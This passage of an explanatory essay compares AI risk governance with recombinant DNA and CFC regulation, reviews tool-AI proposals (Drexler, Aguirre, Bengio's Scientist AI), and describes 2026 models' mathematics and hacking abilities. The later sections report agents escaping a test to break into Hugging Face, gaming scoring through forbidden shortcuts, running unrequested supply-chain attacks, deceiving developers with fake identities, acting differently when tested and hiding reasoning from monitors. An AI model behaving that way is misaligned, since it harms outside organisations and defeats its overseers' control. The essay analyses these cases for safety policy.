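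Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. This restraint is impressive, but it has required little sacrifice so far, because no company sells mirror bacteria and Adamala and colleagues found only limited benefits from them. The harder choices are still to come, since the two scientists admit that nobody has settled which building blocks to restrict. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which also protects against dangerous designs from AI.

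### How a safe refrigerant destroyed ozone

A refrigerator evaporates a liquid inside it, which absorbs heat, then compresses the vapour back into a liquid outside, which releases the heat. Early machines used fluids such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. In the 1930s manufacturers turned to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither poisonous nor flammable. Other manufacturers used CFCs to propel hairspray from cans and to expand plastic foam.

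CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they last for decades in the lower atmosphere and eventually drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains. The simplest version of what follows has two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and then passes it to another oxygen atom. This leaves the chlorine unchanged and able to react again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy up to about 100,000 ozone molecules.

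No use of CFCs required chlorine itself. A refrigerator needs only a fluid that boils at a suitable temperature, and an aerosol can needs only a gas to push out its contents. CFCs' stability was harder to give up, because it also made them safe to handle. But chemists could make fairly stable fluids without chlorine, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost no damage to ozone.

### The treaty that replaced CFCs

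British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. At first, the protocol only required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. After further scientific warnings, governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

A country could have stayed out of the treaty and sold cheap CFCs to everyone else. To prevent this, members banned trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. Rich countries also set up a fund, which has spent more than $4 billion helping developing countries switch. Every country eventually joined.

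Most of the substitutes were not yet on sale in 1987. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had said the year before that it could develop replacements in about five years if regulation gave it a reason to, and the treaty did. Manufacturers switched spray cans to butane and propane or to simple pumps, washed circuit boards with water, and used HFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners. Asthma inhalers had no good alternative at first, so the treaty allowed them to keep using CFCs for about two more decades.

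Countries have now phased out 99 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figure in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly because CFCs last so long. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of these chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to where they were earlier. The 2022 scientific assessment, the latest full one, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, almost 80 years after the treaty.

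Weather still changes the size of the hole from year to year. The hole was among the smallest in decades in 2025, but it was the seventh largest in 48 years of records in 2026, when an unusually strong polar vortex kept the air over Antarctica cold. The 2026 hole covered 10.5 million square miles. A NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

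The substitutes still warmed the climate. A common HFC causes about 1,400 times as much warming as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced was several times worse, so the change helped, but HFC use was growing fast. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs too. WMO says 164 parties have ratified the agreement and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

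### Whether AI can be contained while people learn

Containment worked for recombinant DNA because scientists could find out how dangerous the organisms were before a mistake did irreversible damage. AI developers do something similar when they test a model before release and run it on their own computers, where they can restrict it or switch it off.

AI meets the condition less well as models become more capable. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* was no more dangerous in 1985 than in 1975, so ten years of safe experiments were good evidence that the eleventh would be safe too. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem Berg did not face with bacteria. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an environment built for testing it. A model whose weights have leaked is more like mirror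 life than the bacteria of 1975, because a developer who discovers a danger can no longer tighten the rules.

Weakening an AI also sacrifices more of its usefulness. A weakened bacterium could still copy the gene a scientist wanted to study, but an AI made worse at hacking would also be worse at programming, because both depend on the same skill.

Enforcement would be harder too. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for newer disputes, partly because so much money was involved. In 1975 no company sold a product made with recombinant DNA, and one public agency funded most of the work. AI developers, by contrast, already have customers, investors and competitors.

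### Whether narrow AI is a substitute

Substitution worked for CFCs because people wanted cold food, and another chemical could provide it. The case for narrow AI is similar. Patients want a cancer found or a drug designed, and specialised systems can already do some of this without the abilities that make general AI dangerous. DuPont's experience adds a reason for optimism, since it suggests that a firm rule might push companies to develop much better narrow systems than they have reason to build today.

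The opposing view is that generality is itself the benefit. A company may want a system that can handle problems nobody foresaw, and a thousand single-purpose programs would not give it one. On this view, no narrow system could replace Amodei's virtual biologist or the machines that explosive growth seems to require.

Both views can be right about different uses. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries replaced CFCs one use at a time and left inhalers until later. A similar approach to AI would use narrow systems to read mammograms and weak language models to draft customer-support replies, and reserve the most capable general models for work that nothing else can do.

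Such exceptions would be much riskier for AI. Damage to ozone depends on the total amount of chlorine released, so a treaty that eliminated 99 percent of CFCs eliminated nearly all the harm, and the exception for inhalers hardly mattered. Cutting the use of general AI by 99 percent might leave most of the catastrophic risk in place, because one stolen or uncontrolled model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The remaining models would also need strict containment.

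The market also pushes AI in the other direction, towards general products that replace specialised ones. Once a company has paid to train a general model, it can sell that model for thousands of uses, often more cheaply than others can build a separate system for each. Governments that wanted specialised models to replace general ones would have to make general models more expensive or harder to obtain, as the treaty did with CFCs. They would also need rules for the specialised models, since a genome model can be dangerous without being general.

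## Designs for AI that stays a tool

Replacing general AI with narrow systems would give up the ability to handle problems nobody foresaw. Some researchers think society can keep more of that ability by limiting what AI does instead of what it knows. In most of their designs, a system can answer questions in many fields, but people set the goals and decide what to do with the answers.

### The example of Google Maps

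In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of superintelligence, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reproduces this part of his critique, begins with his example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but only shows them to him.

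The independent writer Gwern Branwen quotes Karnofsky's account of the difference between a tool and an agent in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action, even in an AI with human-level abilities in every field, which would let them always choose to build the tool.

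Showing someone the consequences of a complicated plan is much harder than displaying a route. A driver can compare the route with what she knows of the city. But if a system reports that a DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check this by reading the sequence. Designers could train the system to give explanations that people find convincing, but these may leave out a serious drawback.

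Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI safety, described another problem in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources she controls. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act on its own. She could rule out such plans, but she would then have to accept a worse one.

Despite these objections, a tool is less dangerous than an agent, because a person who gets a suspicious plan can refuse to carry it out. But the objections show that a design has to specify more than that the AI only gives advice.

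### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single agent. He described a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. A service receives a request and limited time and computing power, delivers a result and stops.

The collection can be general even if no single service is. A city that wants a new water-treatment plant could use one service to propose designs, another to estimate their costs, and a third to look for ways they could fail. Engineers would then choose among the designs that remain. If no service exists for some step, the city can use a service that builds new ones by collecting data, training a model and testing it. The collection could eventually cover as many tasks as a general agent could.

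Drexler applied the same idea to AI research. In his account, some services suggest better training methods, others design chips or generate data, and developers use the results to build better services. This feedback loop could be fast, but it does not require any system to have improvement as its goal or to be the self-rewriting AI that many people who worry about superintelligence imagine.

Separate services can also check one another. One can propose designs while another looks for faults in them. Training the two on different data and giving them no shared memory makes it harder for them to cooperate against their users.

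Drexler claims that a collection of AI services would provide nearly all the benefits of general AI, including automated research. His evidence is mostly that engineers already build and test systems for particular tasks, and that customers pay for completed tasks. That makes the proposal plausible, but nobody has measured how much such a collection would achieve compared with an agent.

Developments since 2019 only partly support Drexler. Google's AI co-scientist divides its work among several agents, much as he described. But the agents all run on the same general model, so they may fail in the same ways, and any of them could do the others' jobs.

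Human approval also becomes difficult if AI services build new services quickly. If each review took an hour, 125 people working eight-hour days could review 1,000 new services a day. Reviewing a million a day would take 125,000 people, and developers would be tempted to let the services approve one another.

Drexler accepts that people could still build dangerous agents. Someone could, for example, connect several powerful services and give the combination a goal. In a later post, he writes that the importance of concerns about such agents is "assumed, not debated". The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, which quotes him, replies that the risk of dangerous agents is hardly an argument against tools in particular, because any method that produces a safe general AI could probably produce an unsafe one too.

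### A limit on autonomy, generality and intelligence together

The physicist Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes rules that would stop developers from building the most dangerous kind of agent. He locates the greatest danger in the combination of three properties:

- Autonomy is strong if a system can perform complex, many-step tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so.
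- Generality is strong if it does a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers did not train it for.
- Intelligence is strong if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

By these definitions, a self-driving car is strong in autonomy but not in generality. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-4 only in generality. Aguirre would accept all of them, with rules that become stricter as the properties combine:

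| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on the risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved evidence that the risk is below a set level, and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
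| Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The computing limits are a backstop. Developers would have to report any model that used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training or ran at more than 10^18 operations a second. They could not exceed 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 a second in use unless governments agreed to raise the limits. About 1,000 of the AI chips common in early 2025 can perform 10^18 operations a second, and would take about four months to reach the reporting threshold for training. The caps are 100 times higher than the reporting thresholds, so a cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach the training cap in the same time. Aguirre wrote that the training cap was more than any developer had used.

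If a small model learns from the answers of a large one, the large model's training counts towards the small model's total. Otherwise a developer could stay below the caps by copying most of a huge model's ability into a small one. Enforcing the caps would require large clusters of AI chips to get regular permission from a remote authority, and to stop computing without it. Like the limit Barnett proposes, the caps would have to fall as training became more efficient, and Aguirre would let an international agency lower them.

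For systems below the computing caps, Aguirre relies first on liability, because governments can introduce it faster than detailed regulation. The developer of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer was not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct. Ordinary liability would apply instead if the developer showed that the system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or used no more than a tenth of the computing the caps allow. Aguirre hopes most companies would then choose to build tools.

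Aguirre counts a system as passive only if it can't carry out complex tasks by itself, even after modest modification. He admits that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan poorly or that avoid questions about what to do. Either would reduce the danger, but a model that can't plan would also be less help to a scientist designing an experiment.

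Aguirre claims that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. His best evidence is that many of the most capable systems are narrow and need little computing. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, which puts it far below the caps. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models no larger than GPT-4 could support 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth". That is a forecast. Growth of 10 percent a year also seems incompatible with the rest of the plan, because in Jones and Tonetti's model it requires machines to take over nearly every task, while Aguirre wants people to remain "deeply and centrally involved".

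He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that almost everyone would still benefit if society waited until it could build general AI safely. Whether that is true depends on how long society waits. At a death rate of 1 percent a year, as in Jones's model, nearly 10 percent of the people alive today would die during a ten-year delay, and about a quarter during a 30-year delay.

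### A model that explains but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a system, called Scientist AI, that can be very intelligent and general without being an agent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop it.

The Scientist AI proposal describes dangerous agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. It argues that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI would have no goals and could affect the world only through its answers.

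It has two parts. The first, the world model, produces theories that could explain the available data. It gives each theory a probability based on how well it fits the data and how short it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−length in bits)

Each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability, so a theory must explain the data better to justify being longer.

The second part, the inference machine, estimates the probability that an answer to a question is true. It averages the predictions of all the plausible theories and gives more weight to the more likely ones. For example, suppose two theories explain the data on a new drug equally well. One implies a 1 percent chance of liver damage, and the other, which is three bits longer, implies a 30 percent chance. The longer theory gets an eighth of the shorter one's weight, so the combined estimate is about 4 percent. An ordinary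 AI model might use only the first theory and report 1 percent.

A language model learns to imitate what people write, including their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the drug is safe" as a fact to explain. The person might have written it because the drug is safe, or because they wanted to sell it.

Even a system that only predicts can influence events. If its published forecast showed that a bank was likely to fail, customers might withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking it what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The system would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not pursue a plan across them.

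Bengio and colleagues argue that hidden goals are unlikely to arise, because a theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions would start out 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without them. This argument applies to a system that calculates the probabilities correctly, but a real one would approximate them with a neural network. They say the danger this creates needs more research. So far, researchers have tested the methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of the leading models.

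The main benefit that proponents of these designs hope to keep is faster scientific progress, including in medicine. The system would propose the experiment that would best distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry it out. AlphaFold supports the claim that some important science does not need an agent. It is much less clear whether a discovery like CRISPR could be made without one.

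### Using Scientist AI to check agents

Bengio and colleagues expect companies to build agents anyway, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It would estimate the probability that an action would break a safety rule under at least one plausible interpretation of the rule, and block the action if that probability was too high.

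This approach would let society keep some of the benefits of agents as well as those of tools. It could also be ready sooner, because developers could start by adapting an existing language model. That version would offer weaker protection, since it would retain the model's tendency to imitate people.

A guardrail needs to be extremely accurate to prevent rare disasters. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the guardrail allows any action with less than a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If every action came close to that limit, the agent would cause a catastrophe every 100 days on average. Most actions would be far safer, but it would be very hard to verify that a risk estimated at one in a million was not really one in a thousand. An agent might also do harm through a series of steps that each looked harmless. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at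 least as capable as the agent, so it would have to keep up with the most advanced models.

### The argument that agents will win

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why tools would lose to agents even if they were safer.

The first is economic. If a person takes up half of a stock-trading system's decision time, improving the software can never make the system more than twice as fast. This is the weak-links argument applied to human approval. The person may also eventually stop improving the decisions. In chess tournaments that allowed people to use computers, players once improved the play a lot by choosing among the computers' suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes decided more and more games.

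The second reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to compute, what to learn from and what to try next. Suppose a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each experiment shows only whether it melts at one temperature. An agent that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten experiments to find the melting point within about a degree. A system that learns from experiments at random temperatures would typically need about 2,000.

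Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo. It first learned to predict moves in human games of Go, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from the results. Gwern also argues that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should never do worse than a tool.

The economic argument seems stronger than the one about learning. Many of the choices Gwern counts as agency happen inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on. AlphaGo could practise millions of games without being able to act outside the game. A developer can give a system this kind of freedom in training and still sell a product that only answers questions. Scientist AI would also choose the best temperature to test next, but a person would have to run the experiment. This arrangement keeps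 most of an agent's advantage when experiments are slow and costly, but much less when a computer could run thousands of them a minute.

### What happened to the tools

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, only continued the text it was given. Within weeks, a user had connected it to a computer's command line to see if it could act on its own. Gwern later wrote that GPT-3's skill at imitating agents made him take more seriously the idea that a tool could behave like an agent.

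When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it mostly answered questions. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and Aguirre reports that AI companies informally called 2025 the "year of the agent". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book that argues against building superintelligence, says companies build agents because their users want them. By July 2026, agents were capable enough for one to escape a test and break into another company's systems.

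This is what the economic argument predicted, and it counts against Karnofsky's expectation that general AI would normally be a tool. The evidence on learning is mixed. Language models gained most of their early ability by predicting a fixed collection of text, the kind of training that Gwern expected to fall behind. Developers then improved them with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and receives a reward for success.

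Agents could succeed even if tools could deliver most of the same value. A company will buy an agent that is 5 percent more profitable than a tool, and it does not have to compensate everyone else for the risk this creates. The customer-support assistant and the breast-screening program were both useful without being agents. Nobody has compared tools and agents across the economy, so it is unknown how much value would be lost by using only tools.

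An AI with much less autonomy may also keep most of an agent's speed. Suppose a programming job has 50 steps that each take an AI one minute, and a person needs two minutes to approve a step. The job takes 50 minutes without approval, 150 minutes if a person approves every step, and 60 minutes if a person approves only the five riskiest. Approving only the riskiest steps avoids most of the delay, but it requires a reliable way to identify them, such as the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose.

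### Harm done by the user

People can still misuse an AI that has no goals of its own. Gwern quotes Nick Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system that only answered questions "would be a source of immense power" for whoever controlled it. Bengio and colleagues agree that someone could use Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or write propaganda for an election.

A user could also turn the model into an agent by writing a short program that prompts it for the next step toward a goal, carries out that step, reports the result and prompts it again. The program would supply the memory and goals that the model itself still lacks.

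Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of Scientist AI to judge whether answering a question would be too dangerous. This check could block an obvious request for a weapon. It would work less well where a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same answer, so the developer would also need to give users different levels of access.

Neither protection works against an attacker who has his own copy of the model. Aguirre therefore wants strict limits on which powerful models developers may release to the public. He would also put an expert virology system in a higher risk category even if it were narrow and passive. This exception is sensible because his three properties indicate the risk of loss of control better than the risk of misuse.

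### Whether rivals would keep to the limits

Any country or company that gave up agents would worry that its competitors were still using them. An army that waits for human approval, for example, could lose to one that acts without it. Gwern points to the US drone programme, which has had trouble finding enough pilots and faces pressure to automate more of the work.

A ban on agents would also be hard to verify, because the same chips can run the same model as a tool or as an agent. Inspectors have a better chance of measuring how much computing a cluster does, so Aguirre proposes international limits on computing and leaves autonomy mainly to national law. Those limits might prevent superintelligence, but they would not stop a rival from using a smaller model as an agent.

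*Keep The Future Human* argues that the United States and China both have their own reasons not to build superintelligence, because neither could control it. Its online chapter *Engineering the future* proposes that the US government instead fund a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings to build secure and controllable AI. The argument against superintelligence is persuasive if leaders believe that they would lose control. It gives them little reason to give up a less powerful agent that would help them in a war and that they expect to obey them.

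The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that promoting tools while restricting agents could make matters worse. If somebody builds agents anyway, those agents will have much better planning tools to use. The post suggests that it might be safer to develop agents sooner and tools more slowly. But this would certainly bring one danger forward to avoid a worse one that might never arrive, and it would leave less time to build guardrails. People could also use better tools to find and repair weaknesses before agents could exploit them.

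More hopefully, Bengio and colleagues argue that countries may find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of AI's benefits safely. How much this helps depends on how far agents outperform tools. If tools provided 90 percent of the benefit, a country that broke the agreement would gain little and might provoke its rivals into doing the same. If they provided only 10 percent, few governments would trust one another to limit themselves to tools.

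## One model for mathematics and for hacking: GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos

The leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose agents. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos are language models that can work on their own for hours at a time. Astra is one of the best systems ever built at both mathematics and breaking into computers. If both abilities come from the same skill, Astra is the strongest case for the bundling claim.

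### How general models overtook specialised ones in mathematics

In 2024 the best AI systems for mathematics were specialised. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. It practised on millions of statements and learned from the proofs that passed the check, much as AlphaGo learned from playing against itself. That July, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get nine hours.

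A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, enough for a gold medal. They read the questions and wrote the answers in English, within the same time limit as the students.

AI models then made progress on research problems. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 contains problems that would challenge professional mathematicians. The best model scored about 5 percent when the set appeared in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43 between these results, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but those errors could explain only part of the rise.

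In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

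Most of this still needs checking. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one paper and two others that relied on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Together, these are about 2 percent of the manuscripts, and the number will probably grow, since experts can take months or years to review a major result. Many of the papers come with Lean proofs, which make a mistake in the logic unlikely, but someone must still check that the Lean statement means what the paper claims.

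Even if only half of the results held up, they would go far beyond the school problems that AlphaProof solved. Few have any obvious use in medicine or industry. They matter to the bundling claim because an AI that does original research, which Amodei wants, must be able to work on an unfamiliar problem until it finds an answer.

### Why generality helped

Researchers often solve a problem with an idea from another field. A general model is trained on text about most fields, while AlphaProof could use only what it had learned to express in Lean.

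Training also carries over from one subject to another. Developers improve a model's reasoning by giving it problems whose answers a computer can check, many of them in mathematics and programming, and reinforcing the approaches that work. The model learns to break a problem into parts, test ideas and drop those that fail, which helps with almost any hard problem. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a general model further on mathematics alone. The gains spread to other subjects when they used reinforcement learning, but the model often got worse at other things when they trained it to imitate worked solutions.

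General models also gained the specialists' main advantage, because they can write proofs in Lean and run its checker. OpenAI says its unreleased model spent 88 hours on a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, and another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check.

Specialised systems still lead in some parts of biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, compares Astra with Ledidi, a free program that designs DNA sequences for particular proteins to bind. Astra's designs beat Ledidi's only 11 percent of the time, though they were scored by other computer models and not tested in a laboratory. But the non-profit SecureBio found that a version of Astra that does not refuse requests could rebuild biological AI models from the papers that described them, and that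 the copies reached 83 percent of the published performance. General agents may therefore soon be able to build the specialised tools that outperform them.

### The same skill in hacking

OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

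In one of the tests behind that decision, experts gave Astra the code of a widely used web browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. However, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model often found serious flaws in real systems but never broke into a fully hardened target. The two results may differ because the testers chose different targets or gave the model different amounts of time.

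The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike its earlier test networks, this one had no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. In December, AISI announced that Astra had succeeded in all 11 runs it finished and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. Astra's predecessor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

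The test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error let the models start further inside it than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but still told organisations to reassess their risks.

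AISI's description of how the models succeeded is the best evidence that the benefit and the danger have a common cause. The models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they learned and built their own tools, much as laboratory researchers do. They also drew on cryptography and knowledge of operating systems, which every security engineer needs. A developer could train a model to refuse to attack a network, but could hardly remove its ability to investigate an unfamiliar system without also making it worse at mathematics and programming.

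### Agents that left their tests

OpenAI says Astra could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI had already seen earlier models take unauthorised actions.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

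These details weaken Kaplan's account, in which a model told to attempt advanced attacks simply finished its task. OpenAI wanted the agents to attack the test's targets, not to organise themselves and attack another company. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Nobody lost control permanently, but for about a week OpenAI apparently did not know it had anything to correct.

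The agents did not need strange goals to do this. Training rewards a model for scoring well and for persisting when its first approach fails. This makes the model useful on hard problems, but it also encourages cheating when the honest route is too difficult. OpenAI later gave models a set of very hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 59.6 percent of cases and solved the problem honestly in 0.3 percent.

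Other companies and testers had similar problems. Claude models, including Mythos 5, broke into three real organisations because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. AISI found 19 cases in which agents went outside one of its tests, and called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". OpenAI says that two of the 19 cases involved one of its models and the rest involved another company's.

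Testers reached different conclusions about whether Astra behaves better than its predecessors. In OpenAI's tests, it never tried the forbidden shortcut. In simulations of about 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's staff, it did things that a reasonable user would strongly object to roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI found the opposite in a simulation that resembled the summer's incidents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports on a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will install, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers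 and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes took an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since an older model that tried the same attack and failed would not count as completing one. AISI also warns that Astra may have noticed that the environment was a simulation and behaved differently. Even so, the result makes it hard to rely on OpenAI's tests alone. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as saying that a fall in specific misbehaviours to near zero looks like "papering over specific problems". If he is right, a model can pass tests based on past incidents and still misbehave in a new situation.

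The models' reasoning is also getting harder to monitor. Developers look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working on an answer. In one test, OpenAI asked each model which official was known as "the masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning this way unless asked to, but a monitor that reads only the notes could miss a plan the model worked out without writing it down.

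### One model with several levels of access

Developers have responded mainly with tiered access. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that the previous version, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, although it did not reach the company's threshold for creating new chemical or biological weapons.

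OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate classifiers that monitor the conversation. Approved security workers can get fewer restrictions through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the ordinary models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models with extra training in security work. The newest Red model is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI released in November. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports its results.

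The table shows how often the models completed different kinds of request:

| Request | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an attack that proves a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% | 96% |
| Attack a client's systems to test them | 7.4% | 76.9% | 97% |
| Advanced attacks, such as combining several flaws | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3.5% | 95% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

The first two columns are for Astra and the last is for GPT-6 Cyber, except where the table names another model. The rise from 2.4 to 92 percent involves no new ability, because the same model underlies both figures.

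Approved users must give up some privacy and convenience. Individuals can get GPT-6 Cyber only by invitation, after identity checks and a legal declaration, and they need a physical security key. Companies must show that they use managed computers and limit what each employee can do.

The safeguards also block some harmless requests from people without special access. SecureBio tested Astra's biology safeguards with a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the harmful ones, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still gave some kind of answer to roughly one in six. It also refused nearly 5 percent of the harmless requests, up from 1 percent for Sol.

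The model also has to refuse when people try to trick it. Astra resisted 91.5 percent of the adversarial cyber prompts in one OpenAI test. If an attacker could try ten unrelated tricks with those odds, at least one would work about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that do not depend on the model's judgement. Four outside companies attacked the whole system and found no trick that unlocked most of Astra's hacking ability.

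OpenAI has so far gone further and kept the model behind its mathematics to itself. Mathematicians received the papers but not a system that might also break into networks. They can't choose what the model works on next, and OpenAI did not publish the prompts it used. This arrangement works much better for proofs, which are equally useful whoever found them, than for a doctor or engineer who needs help with their own problem.

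### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

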